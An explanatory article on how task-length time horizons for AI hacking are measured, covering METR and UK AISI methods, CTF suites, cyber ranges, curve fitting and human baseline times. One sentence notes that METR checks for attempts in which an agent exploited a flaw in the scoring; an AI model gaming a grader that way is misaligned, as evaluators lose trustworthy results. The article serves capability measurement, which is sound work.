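# Task-length time horizons for AI hacking: how they are measured and what they predict

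## What does it mean that an AI can do a hacking task of a given length?

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in 2025 for software work. Independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have since applied it to offensive cybersecurity, which involves finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. They mainly use it to estimate the doubling time, which is the number of months the best models' horizon takes to double.

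AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, so long as those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's own set. The 16 minutes is how long the tasks take human experts, not how long Claude can hack. The figure would change with a different token budget, success rate or set of tasks.

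### The agent and its token budget

A language model such as Sonnet 4.5 only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands and shows it the results. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of 40 hacking challenges for testing models, describes a typical scaffold. The model reads a description of its goal and writes a response that contains a command. The scaffold runs the command on a test machine and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of permitted rounds. Researchers call the combination of model and scaffold an agent. The model can be one that its developer keeps on its own servers, like Sonnet 4.5, or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

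A time horizon applies to a model and its scaffold together. When Zhang and colleagues swapped their standard scaffold for versions with a fuller terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse. METR first tries each new model on a small practice set and picks a scaffold that suits it, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AISI uses a simple scaffold and accepts that this lowers the scores.

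Tokens are the chunks of text, often a short word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. The token budget is the maximum number it may process and produce in one attempt. AISI considers its 2.5 million budget low. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks and expects that models would still improve with more. It keeps the cap partly so that results from different years stay comparable, and partly because without it recent models reach the test's ceiling, meaning they complete nearly all of the longest tasks and AISI can no longer calculate a horizon. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon was measured under this cap, so it probably understates what the model could do with a larger budget.

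### Eighty per cent of the time

To find a horizon, researchers run an agent on many tasks of different lengths, fit a curve of its success rate against the time humans take, and read off the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success probability. Choosing a higher success probability gives a shorter horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Two published horizons for the same model can therefore differ by that much simply because they use different success probabilities.

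The 80% describes success across a collection of tasks rather than the agent's chance on each one, and the agent may never solve some of them. METR's example is GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at roughly a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. This is one reason why, in a note published by METR (2026), one of the 2025 paper's main authors warned against assuming that a model can be given all work shorter than its horizon. Another is that some jobs are only worth automating at 98% reliability or more, and horizons at 99% can't be measured without far larger and cleaner sets of tasks. According to the note, this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each band of lengths.

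### Sixteen minutes for whom?

The 16 minutes is how long a human expert takes, or would probably take, to do the task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks (these timings are called human baselines) and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

"Expert" here means someone who knows the field but has never seen the particular system. METR uses the same idea for its own tasks and suggests picturing a new hire or a freelance contractor. People who look after a system every day would often be much quicker, so a task that METR counts as two hours long may take them far less time.

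Task length also refers to one connected piece of work. METR thinks of a long task as something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. It would not count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

### What counts as a hacking task

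The condition about similar tasks matters because horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. METR reports in its note that models' horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where they must operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. METR also puts Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Hacking includes several kinds of work. In an offensive cyber task, an agent must find a weakness in a system and use it, for instance to read protected data or take control of a machine. Researchers set these tasks in formats that vary considerably in realism.

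Much of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are self-contained security puzzles whose solution is a hidden string, the flag. Human teams have long competed at them for training and for prizes. In one challenge, which Zhang and colleagues took from a Hong Kong competition, the agent receives the files of a website that requires one-time passwords at login. It must find and exploit two flaws in the site to recover the flag. An attempt is scored by whether the submitted string matches the flag. Some challenges are simple exercises and others closely simulate professional work, but each usually tests a single skill. AISI estimates time horizons from its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained hacking tasks in areas such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

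In a second format, the agent must reproduce a known vulnerability. *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets a written description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and must produce a test that triggers it. Using real flaws makes the material more realistic than most puzzles, but the agent is told that a flaw exists and roughly what it is, which an attacker looking for something new would not know. The *CyberGym* experiments did, however, also find 34 previously unknown flaws.

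Cyber ranges are the largest of the tests. A range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps, so an early failure can block everything after it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that even expert-level CTF challenges test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across several machines. "The Last Ones", an AISI range that imitates a corporate network, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI counts the steps completed, so an agent that stalls halfway still produces a usable result. But the range has no defenders, and AISI does not penalize agents for setting off alarms. AISI had only two ranges when it published the Sonnet 4.5 example. Horizon estimates need many tasks of many lengths, so AISI left the ranges out, and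 the 16-minute figure comes entirely from the narrow suite.

### Human time, running time and endurance

People who meet the measure for the first time often take a 16-minute horizon to mean that the AI works for 16 minutes. One of AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in spring 2026, shows how far apart the two can be. The task was a piece of reverse engineering that involved building a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions. According to AISI, as Digital Today reported, a human security expert could spend about 12 hours on it. GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. It had no human help, and the bill for using the model came to $1.73, in the Ars Technica report that Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) quotes. On the scale of time horizons this is a 12-hour task, and the fact that the model was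 nearly 70 times faster does not enter into it. (Nor does one solved task amount to a 12-hour horizon, which would need a record of success across many tasks of about that length.)

That ratio is extreme, but METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, look up less information, and often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages. METR does not publish exact running times because they depend heavily on the setup and on which company's computers run the model.

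How long an AI takes to finish a task is a poor measure of its ability. Zero Energy is a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Treating these running times as time horizons would make the slower model, GPT-6 Astra, look almost three times as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

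How long an agent can keep working is a separate matter. It depends partly on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times what AISI allows per task in its narrow suite. It also depends on the scaffold, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes agents using context compaction in long attempts on "The Last Ones", which condenses the record of earlier work so that the attempt can continue.

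An agent can also keep working without making progress. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 on their software tasks and found that in 12 the model kept repeating actions that did not work. Among 32 failed runs by o1, a later OpenAI model, only 2 showed this problem, but in 16 the model gave up too early. Repeating failed actions does not lengthen an agent's time horizon, and giving up early shortens it because every abandoned task counts as a failure.

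### Where the measure came from

Tests of AI hackers first used human solving times to grade difficulty. *Cybench* draws its challenges from four competitions, each with its own standard for labelling a challenge "easy" or "hard". To put them all on one scale, it used the first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they also tracked how hard the challenges were for AI models. Without hints, the models of 2024 solved nothing that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes, but most of their attempts at challenges up to that length succeeded. Those models are long out of date, but this pattern is very nearly a time horizon. It lacked a fitted curve and a series of models over time.

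Kwa and colleagues supplied both in March 2025, for software tasks. They credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing to describe AI capability by how long tasks take people. They timed people with relevant skills on most of their 170 tasks, which ranged from one second to 30 hours, then tested models released from 2019 onwards. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over the whole period, it doubled about every seven months. A few months later Peters, a software engineer, applied the same method to hacking tasks in his own time and at his own expense.

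The usual alternative is a percentage score, which is hard to compare across different sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest of the four levels in AISI's collection of CTF challenges, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A smaller model called CWM solved 25% of *Cybench* when it had ten tries at each challenge, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). We can't tell from these percentages how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the challenges, because each is a share of a different set. Percentages also stop measuring progress once a test becomes too easy. By February 2026, every leading model solved all of AISI's basic tasks. Task length is measured in minutes and hours, so researchers can add harder tasks or change the test altogether and still plot the results on the same scale, as long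 as they know how long people take to do the new tasks.

Time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. This is true on average, and in METR's data human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in how often models succeeded. But there are exceptions, some of them unexplained. Some of the models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* did better on *Cybench* challenges labelled hard than on those labelled medium. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which should rise with the hours they take, had no relation to how often a model completed them, and the METR note has no explanation for this. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", but uses them because they give it a measure of AI autonomy from which it can draw a trend.

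## How is a cyber time horizon calculated?

Researchers fit a curve to each model's successes and failures to get its horizon, then fit a line through the horizons of successive models to get the doubling time. Cyber studies take both steps from Kwa and colleagues, with small changes.

### Tasks, times and attempts

The tasks have to cover a wide range of lengths, because the set must include something the oldest model can do and something the newest can't. Peters used hacking tasks ranging from half a second to 25 hours, and wrote 200 short terminal exercises to fill a gap among the shortest tasks.

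METR then gives each task a single human time. If several people completed the task, this is the geometric mean of their times. For example, if one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average, because a few very slow people distort it less.

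Each model usually attempts each task several times, because an agent can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task, and METR now runs six. Peters could run only one, and he later planned three to five to make his curves less noisy. Each attempt is scored as a success or a failure, which is simple when the goal is to recover a flag. For tasks with a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark at the level human experts had reached. METR also looks for attempts in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide how to score them.

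### The curve

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

P(success) is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a human expert takes to complete it, and h₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon. The difference log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. It is positive for tasks shorter than the horizon and negative for longer ones. When t equals h₅₀, the difference is zero, so exp(0) is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

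The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by exp(β). According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged roughly 0.6 on the original paper's software tasks, so each doubling multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8.

In item response theory, exam designers have long used curves of this shape to relate a student's ability to a question's difficulty. They usually estimate difficulty from the students' answers, but Kwa and colleagues set it equal to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. This puts a model's ability on a scale of minutes and hours and lets researchers calculate its horizon without using other models' results. A computer then finds the values of h₅₀ and β that make the model's record of successes and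 failures most probable.

The 80% horizon, h₈₀, comes from the same curve. Setting P(success) to 0.8 and t to h₈₀ gives exp(−β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ h₈₀)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and rearranging,

log₂ h₈₀ = log₂ h₅₀ − ln 4 / β

where ln 4 is about 1.39. The 80% horizon therefore lies 1.39/β halvings below the 50% horizon. (Anyone comparing published slopes should check which logarithm they use. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses natural logarithms throughout, and on that scale a slope of 0.6 becomes 0.87.)

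Two models with the same 50% horizon can have 80% horizons that differ by almost a factor of two. Suppose both have a 50% horizon of 192 minutes. This is close to the roughly three hours that Lyptus Research, a group that studies AI hacking, found for leading models of early 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If one model has a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is 2.31 halvings lower, or about 39 minutes. If the other has a slope of 1.0, its 80% horizon is about 73 minutes. On tasks longer than 192 minutes, the model with the shallower slope is more likely to succeed. For example, a 12-hour task is 1.91 doublings above 192 minutes, and that model has about a 24% chance of completing it, compared with about 13% for the model with the steeper slope.

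### Why a horizon needs failures as well as successes

Suppose the longest tasks in a hacking suite are six that take 12 hours each, and a model completes all six. With β at 0.6, the model would have a 41% chance of doing this if its horizon were 100 hours and an 88% chance if it were 1,000 hours. At 10,000 hours, the chance would be higher still. No value of h₅₀ fits best, because raising it always makes the six successes more probable.

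A single failure is enough to produce an estimate, but one more failure can change it greatly. If we ignore all shorter tasks and keep β fixed, the best-fitting horizon is 77 hours when the model completes five of the six tasks and 27 hours when it completes four. A weak model that fails every task has the opposite problem, because lowering h₅₀ always improves the fit, so no value fits best.

The precision of a horizon estimate depends much more on the number of tasks near the horizon than on the size of the suite. In a logistic fit, the information that a task provides about h₅₀ is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of completing it, so it is greatest when P is 50%. A task that the model completes 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it completes half the time. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that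 METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons lay during 2025.

METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with its tasks, and AISI reports very wide upper error margins for models that complete nearly all of its longest tasks.

### Related tasks and margins of error

Many tasks come in families, such as several versions of one programming problem. A model that solves one version will probably solve the others, so twenty versions provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated tasks. Kwa and colleagues give each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four separate tasks. METR found that leaving out the weights changes its horizons by less than 10%.

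Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how much a horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. They redraw the task families at random, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. They then redraw the tasks within each family and the attempts within each task in the same way, and refit the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the 95% interval. AISI draws 1,000 resamples of tasks and runs. Redrawing at each level avoids treating every attempt as independent evidence, which would make the interval much too narrow.

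Time horizon estimates have wide confidence intervals, and METR's often run from half the central estimate to double it. They were wider before January 2026, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

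A bootstrap only resamples the tasks that researchers already have, so it can't show whether the whole suite is easier for models than real hacking. METR's version also treats every human completion time as exact.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To estimate a trend, researchers plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line:

log₂ h₅₀ = a + b × (release date)

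If dates are in months, the slope b is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is 1/b months. A horizon that rises from 24 to 192 minutes in 18 months has doubled three times, so b is one sixth and the doubling time is six months. On a graph with a linear scale, this straight line becomes an exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for software, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

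This interval is much narrower than those around single horizons, because the errors in those horizons tend to be in the same direction. If a suite's long tasks are unusually easy for AI models, every model's horizon comes out too high. When they are all too high by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. So researchers can know roughly how fast horizons are growing even when they are fairly unsure whether a model's horizon is two hours or four.

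If β is the same for every model, the formula for h₈₀ gives log₂ h₈₀ as log₂ h₅₀ minus a constant, so choosing 80% instead of 50% lowers the trend line without changing its slope. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times, 207 days at 50% and 204 at 80%. If newer models had steeper curves than older ones, 80% horizons would double faster than 50% horizons.

Researchers fit the trend line only to the best, or "frontier", models. Companies also release small, cheap models, and including them would make the trend reflect decisions about what to sell as well as progress in the best models. Researchers define "frontier" in different ways. In its study of other domains, METR kept a model only if its horizon exceeded every earlier one. This rule is objective, but it favours models that scored well by chance. Peters labelled seven of his nine models "state of the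 art" and fitted his trend to those. He left out o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that had a slightly longer horizon than the flagship models he included.

Because the trend line is fitted to so few points, a single model can shift it. AISI refitted its trend with each model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The trend may not be a straight line on a log scale, which would mean exponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. A later LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the data can't show which shape is right.

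### Does success fall smoothly with length?

On a logistic curve, the success rate declines steadily as tasks take humans longer, and it approaches 100% on very short tasks. Results on METR's software tasks roughly follow this pattern. Kwa and colleagues call the fit "fairly good", but their data show a jump at about one minute, where one collection of tasks ends and another begins, so the kind of task evidently matters as well as its length. Models also fail very easy tasks more often than the curve predicts. For hacking, Peters reports a pseudo-R² of between 0.25 and 0.40 for his models, which he considers good. This statistic measures how much better the curve predicts success than a single average rate would. However, he had few tasks longer than about ten minutes, so his data provide little evidence of how well the curve fits longer tasks.

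In some fields the assumption fails. METR tried the method on questions about videos, using video length in place of human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending such a shallow decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but we can learn very little about the model from that figure. METR drops a set of tasks from its main analysis if more than half the models have a slope below 0.25, meaning that each doubling of length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

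A slope can also weaken over time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time was related to success for weaker models but hardly at all for the best ones, which had nearly mastered the set. METR's software tasks showed no such weakening in 2025. Anyone using a hacking suite would have to check for it again as models approach the maximum score.

METR suspects that video length predicts so little because a question about a long video takes no more steps than a question about a short one. Longer software tasks do take more steps, and each one is another chance to fail.

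### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, built a simpler model on this idea. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h₅₀)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it must succeed on both days.

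Ord's model has no slope to estimate, so its 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, of its 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 192 minutes therefore gives an 80% horizon of 62 minutes, compared with 39 minutes (a ratio of 0.20) from the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its ratio of about 0.25 lies between those of the two curves. Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, and preferred it because it was simpler.

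Ord also noticed that a constant rate of failure did not fit the human data. The human experts in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at recovering from their mistakes. Ord also suggested that the data combine people of different abilities, and the average of several decay curves falls more slowly than a single curve would.

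Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate by fitting a curve in which it could change. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last, adds a parameter k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that agents probably do not have a constant rate of failure after all.

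Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern even if the risk of failure within each task never changed. The result therefore does not quite show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a particular task. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded in every attempt or failed in every attempt, which suggests that the differences in difficulty are large.

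This table sets the 50% horizon at 192 minutes and gives the chance of success under each curve.

| Human time | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 1.0 | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 12 minutes | 92% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| 48 minutes | 77% | 88% | 84% | 74% |
| 192 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 384 minutes | 35% | 27% | 25% | 35% |
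| 12 hours | 24% | 13% | 7% | 22% |

The logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 and the Weibull curve are nearly the same for tasks of 48 minutes or longer, but for one-minute tasks the Weibull curve gives almost three times as many failures. In METR's data, Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, and that the two gave similar horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%. The horizons differ more at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic one. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks to tell the curves apart at very low failure rates. The choice of curve matters much less for the 50% and 80% horizons in cyber studies.

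### METR's correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fits. They had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model completes most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It generally raised 80% horizons, because the 50% and 80% horizons are closer together on a steeper curve.

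METR then tested how other reasonable choices would change the estimates, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected 50% horizon was just under 12 hours. It was the strongest model measured at the time, so its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and it had the fewest failures on long tasks to constrain its curve. In one experiment, METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and moving the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

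METR also tried about ten other curves, including the Weibull and several that assume no particular shape. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR hid one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, which suggests the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time.

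The choice of tasks mattered at least as much as the curve. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing a handful of public machine-learning tasks, which the model solved nearly every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Errors in the human times probably inflate the longest horizons too, since the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. METR added artificial errors to its human times, measured how the horizons changed, and worked backwards to guess what the horizons would be with error-free times. Opus 4.6's came out 25 to 40% lower, though METR stresses that this is very uncertain.

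These alternatives mostly gave results within the 95% intervals METR had already published. METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and it affects cyber suites more. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more when it did this analysis, while AISI's narrow cyber suite has six.

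## Where do the human times come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Researchers need a human time for every task in a suite before they can fit a curve, and many of those times are estimates. Researchers can time experts at work or take times from hacking competition records. They can also ask experts to estimate how long a task would take, or estimate it themselves with a language model's help. These methods have different biases, and most cyber studies mix them.

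### Timing experts

METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks, some of which involve cybersecurity, and AISI did the same for over a third of its narrow cyber suite. The measured times depend on who is hired. Kwa and colleagues think the people they timed were much more skilled than the average software engineer, so the recorded times may be shorter than an ordinary professional would need.

Failed attempts are a bigger problem, because METR averages only the successful ones. Suppose five experts each spend up to eight hours on a hard task, and two finish, in five and six hours. METR's method would record about five and a half hours, even though the other three needed more than eight. Treating each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted would raise the figure. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a more extreme example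 from someone who contributed to HCAST, one of METR's task collections. A task that takes people 1 to 100 hours would get about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 10 hours, provided somebody finishes each, because the people who need days drop out of the record. Leaving out failures therefore makes tasks look too short, and the bias is probably worst for the longest ones.

AISI doesn't explain in its post how it handles failures. It warns that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed, and that it has only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks.

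Expert time is expensive, but not prohibitively so. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered up to $100 an hour. A Stanford project on how expert hackers work offered $2,000 for about ten hours, according to Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*. At those rates, timing three people on one 12-hour task would cost between $3,600 and $7,200, if all three finished. Kwa and colleagues also note that realistic hard tasks often have success criteria so complex that a person must grade each attempt.

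A model's horizon depends mainly on tasks of about that length, so the shortage of human timings for long tasks affects some models much more than others. AISI's horizons for the newest models depend mainly on long tasks, which have the fewest human baselines.

### Competition records

CTF competitions log when each team submits a flag, so researchers can get human times without timing anyone themselves. Competitors start with only the challenge and its description, though many have practised on similar puzzles for years. *Cybench* uses the fastest team's time, which is usually shorter than a typical expert would need alone, because the team may have several members and was the quickest of all those that entered. This time also depends on the size of the competition, since the fastest of a thousand teams will generally be quicker than the fastest of ten. Teams that never solve the challenge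 don't affect it.

Some errors instead make the human times too long. As Peters notes, teams may work on several challenges at once or one after another, so a challenge that a team leaves until last can seem to take much longer than it did.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) relies less on a single exceptional team. It calculates a horizon from the times of the top 1% of human teams at Cyber Apocalypse, a six-day competition in March 2025. Of the 8,129 teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge, so the times still come from an elite group of at most about 80 teams.

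A horizon also means something different when the human times come from teams. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines a hacking horizon by how long a top professional team of five would take. If the work divides evenly, a task that takes the team one hour would take one member five hours, so a one-hour horizon is a greater achievement under this definition than under AISI's.

### Estimates by experts and by language models

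Experts can estimate a time for a task that nobody has finished, so using estimates keeps the hardest tasks in the data. But the estimates can be badly wrong in either direction, as AISI acknowledges about its own. The HCAST contributor, for example, reports writing a task for which METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

AISI can't use competition records instead of estimates for all of its CTF challenges. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, it adapted some from public competitions but commissioned others, which have no competition records.

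Peters relied far more on estimates. Of his 552 tasks, only the 40 *Cybench* challenges had times from real competitors. For the 200 terminal exercises he wrote himself, he timed some by hand and estimated the rest. The other 312 tasks comprised 162 that involved translating plain English into terminal commands and 150 hacking challenges from two other collections. He estimated times for a few of these himself as reference points, had the language model Claude Opus 4 estimate more, reviewed its answers and repeated the process.

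Peters is a software engineer, not a security professional, and writes that he relied more on the AI as tasks became longer and more complex. He had hoped to collect submission times from old competition websites, but most of the pages had disappeared, and the researchers who compiled the challenge collections did not reply.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used *Cybench*'s first-solve times as reference points for the 150 hacking challenges, so any bias in those times carried over to its estimates. A reader commented on the LessWrong version that the fastest time in a group isn't what a typical expert would take. Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason why his hacking horizons were so much shorter than METR's software horizons.

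Fully automated estimates depend on reference points too. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human times from how models perform, includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced security researcher would need for a *Cybench* challenge. The prompt supplies typical times, such as five to ten hours for expert challenges with complex chains of steps. It also includes a warning that CTF challenges often contain time-consuming dead ends and that difficulty labels can mislead. The model's answer therefore partly reflects the prompt writers' own beliefs about how long such challenges take.

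### Ten professionals

In November 2025 Peters announced that he and Jack Payne would pay a security expert to estimate task times and reconcile the estimates with first-solve times where available. The study that followed in 2026 used ten professionals. It came from Lyptus Research, the Australian non-profit that grew out of Peters's grant-funded work, according to Manifund's *What this grant produced*.

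Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research, describes the result as 291 tasks with completion transcripts and time estimates that the professionals had calibrated. Miller (2026), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, a conference talk on his work with Peters and Payne, describes giving tasks of increasing length to people as well as models. But neither Clark nor Miller reports how many of the 291 tasks a person completed, how many had only an estimated time from the professionals, or how closely the estimates matched measured times.

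A rough calculation suggests that many of the longer tasks have only estimated human times. The recruitment notice asked for at least 6 to 12 hours of work, with 30 or more for people whose skills were a strong match. Suppose all ten had worked 30 hours, for a total of 300. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, even the shortest of its *CyberGym* tasks takes nearly three hours, so 300 hours would cover only about a hundred tasks of that length, with one person on each. The Decoder reports that Lyptus has put its data online, so others can check.

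The summary also gives the range of human times in each collection. The table compares these with the ranges Peters used in 2025.

| Task collection | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (Peters's terminal exercises) | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash (English into terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' challenges) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
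| NYU CTF (university competitions) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| *Cybench* (professional-level competitions) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The shortest time in each of the three CTF collections rose at least 18-fold. The longest times changed much less, and the longest *Cybench* time fell by three quarters. The choice of tasks may explain part of this, because Lyptus used fewer and may have left out the quickest and slowest. Still, the pattern fits what Peters and his reader suspected. A task that the fastest team in a competition solves in two minutes could easily take a working professional half an hour, while a 25-hour first-solve time may include sleep or a lot of work on other challenges.

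### What wrong times do to the trend

Let t be the time a task really takes a typical expert, and r the time that researchers record. A simple model of the error is

r = c · t^γ

If γ is 1, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor, c. This moves the trend line up or down but doesn't change the doubling time. For example, if all the recorded times are half what they should be and the doubling time is 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, models will appear to reach any given horizon 4.7 months later than they really do.

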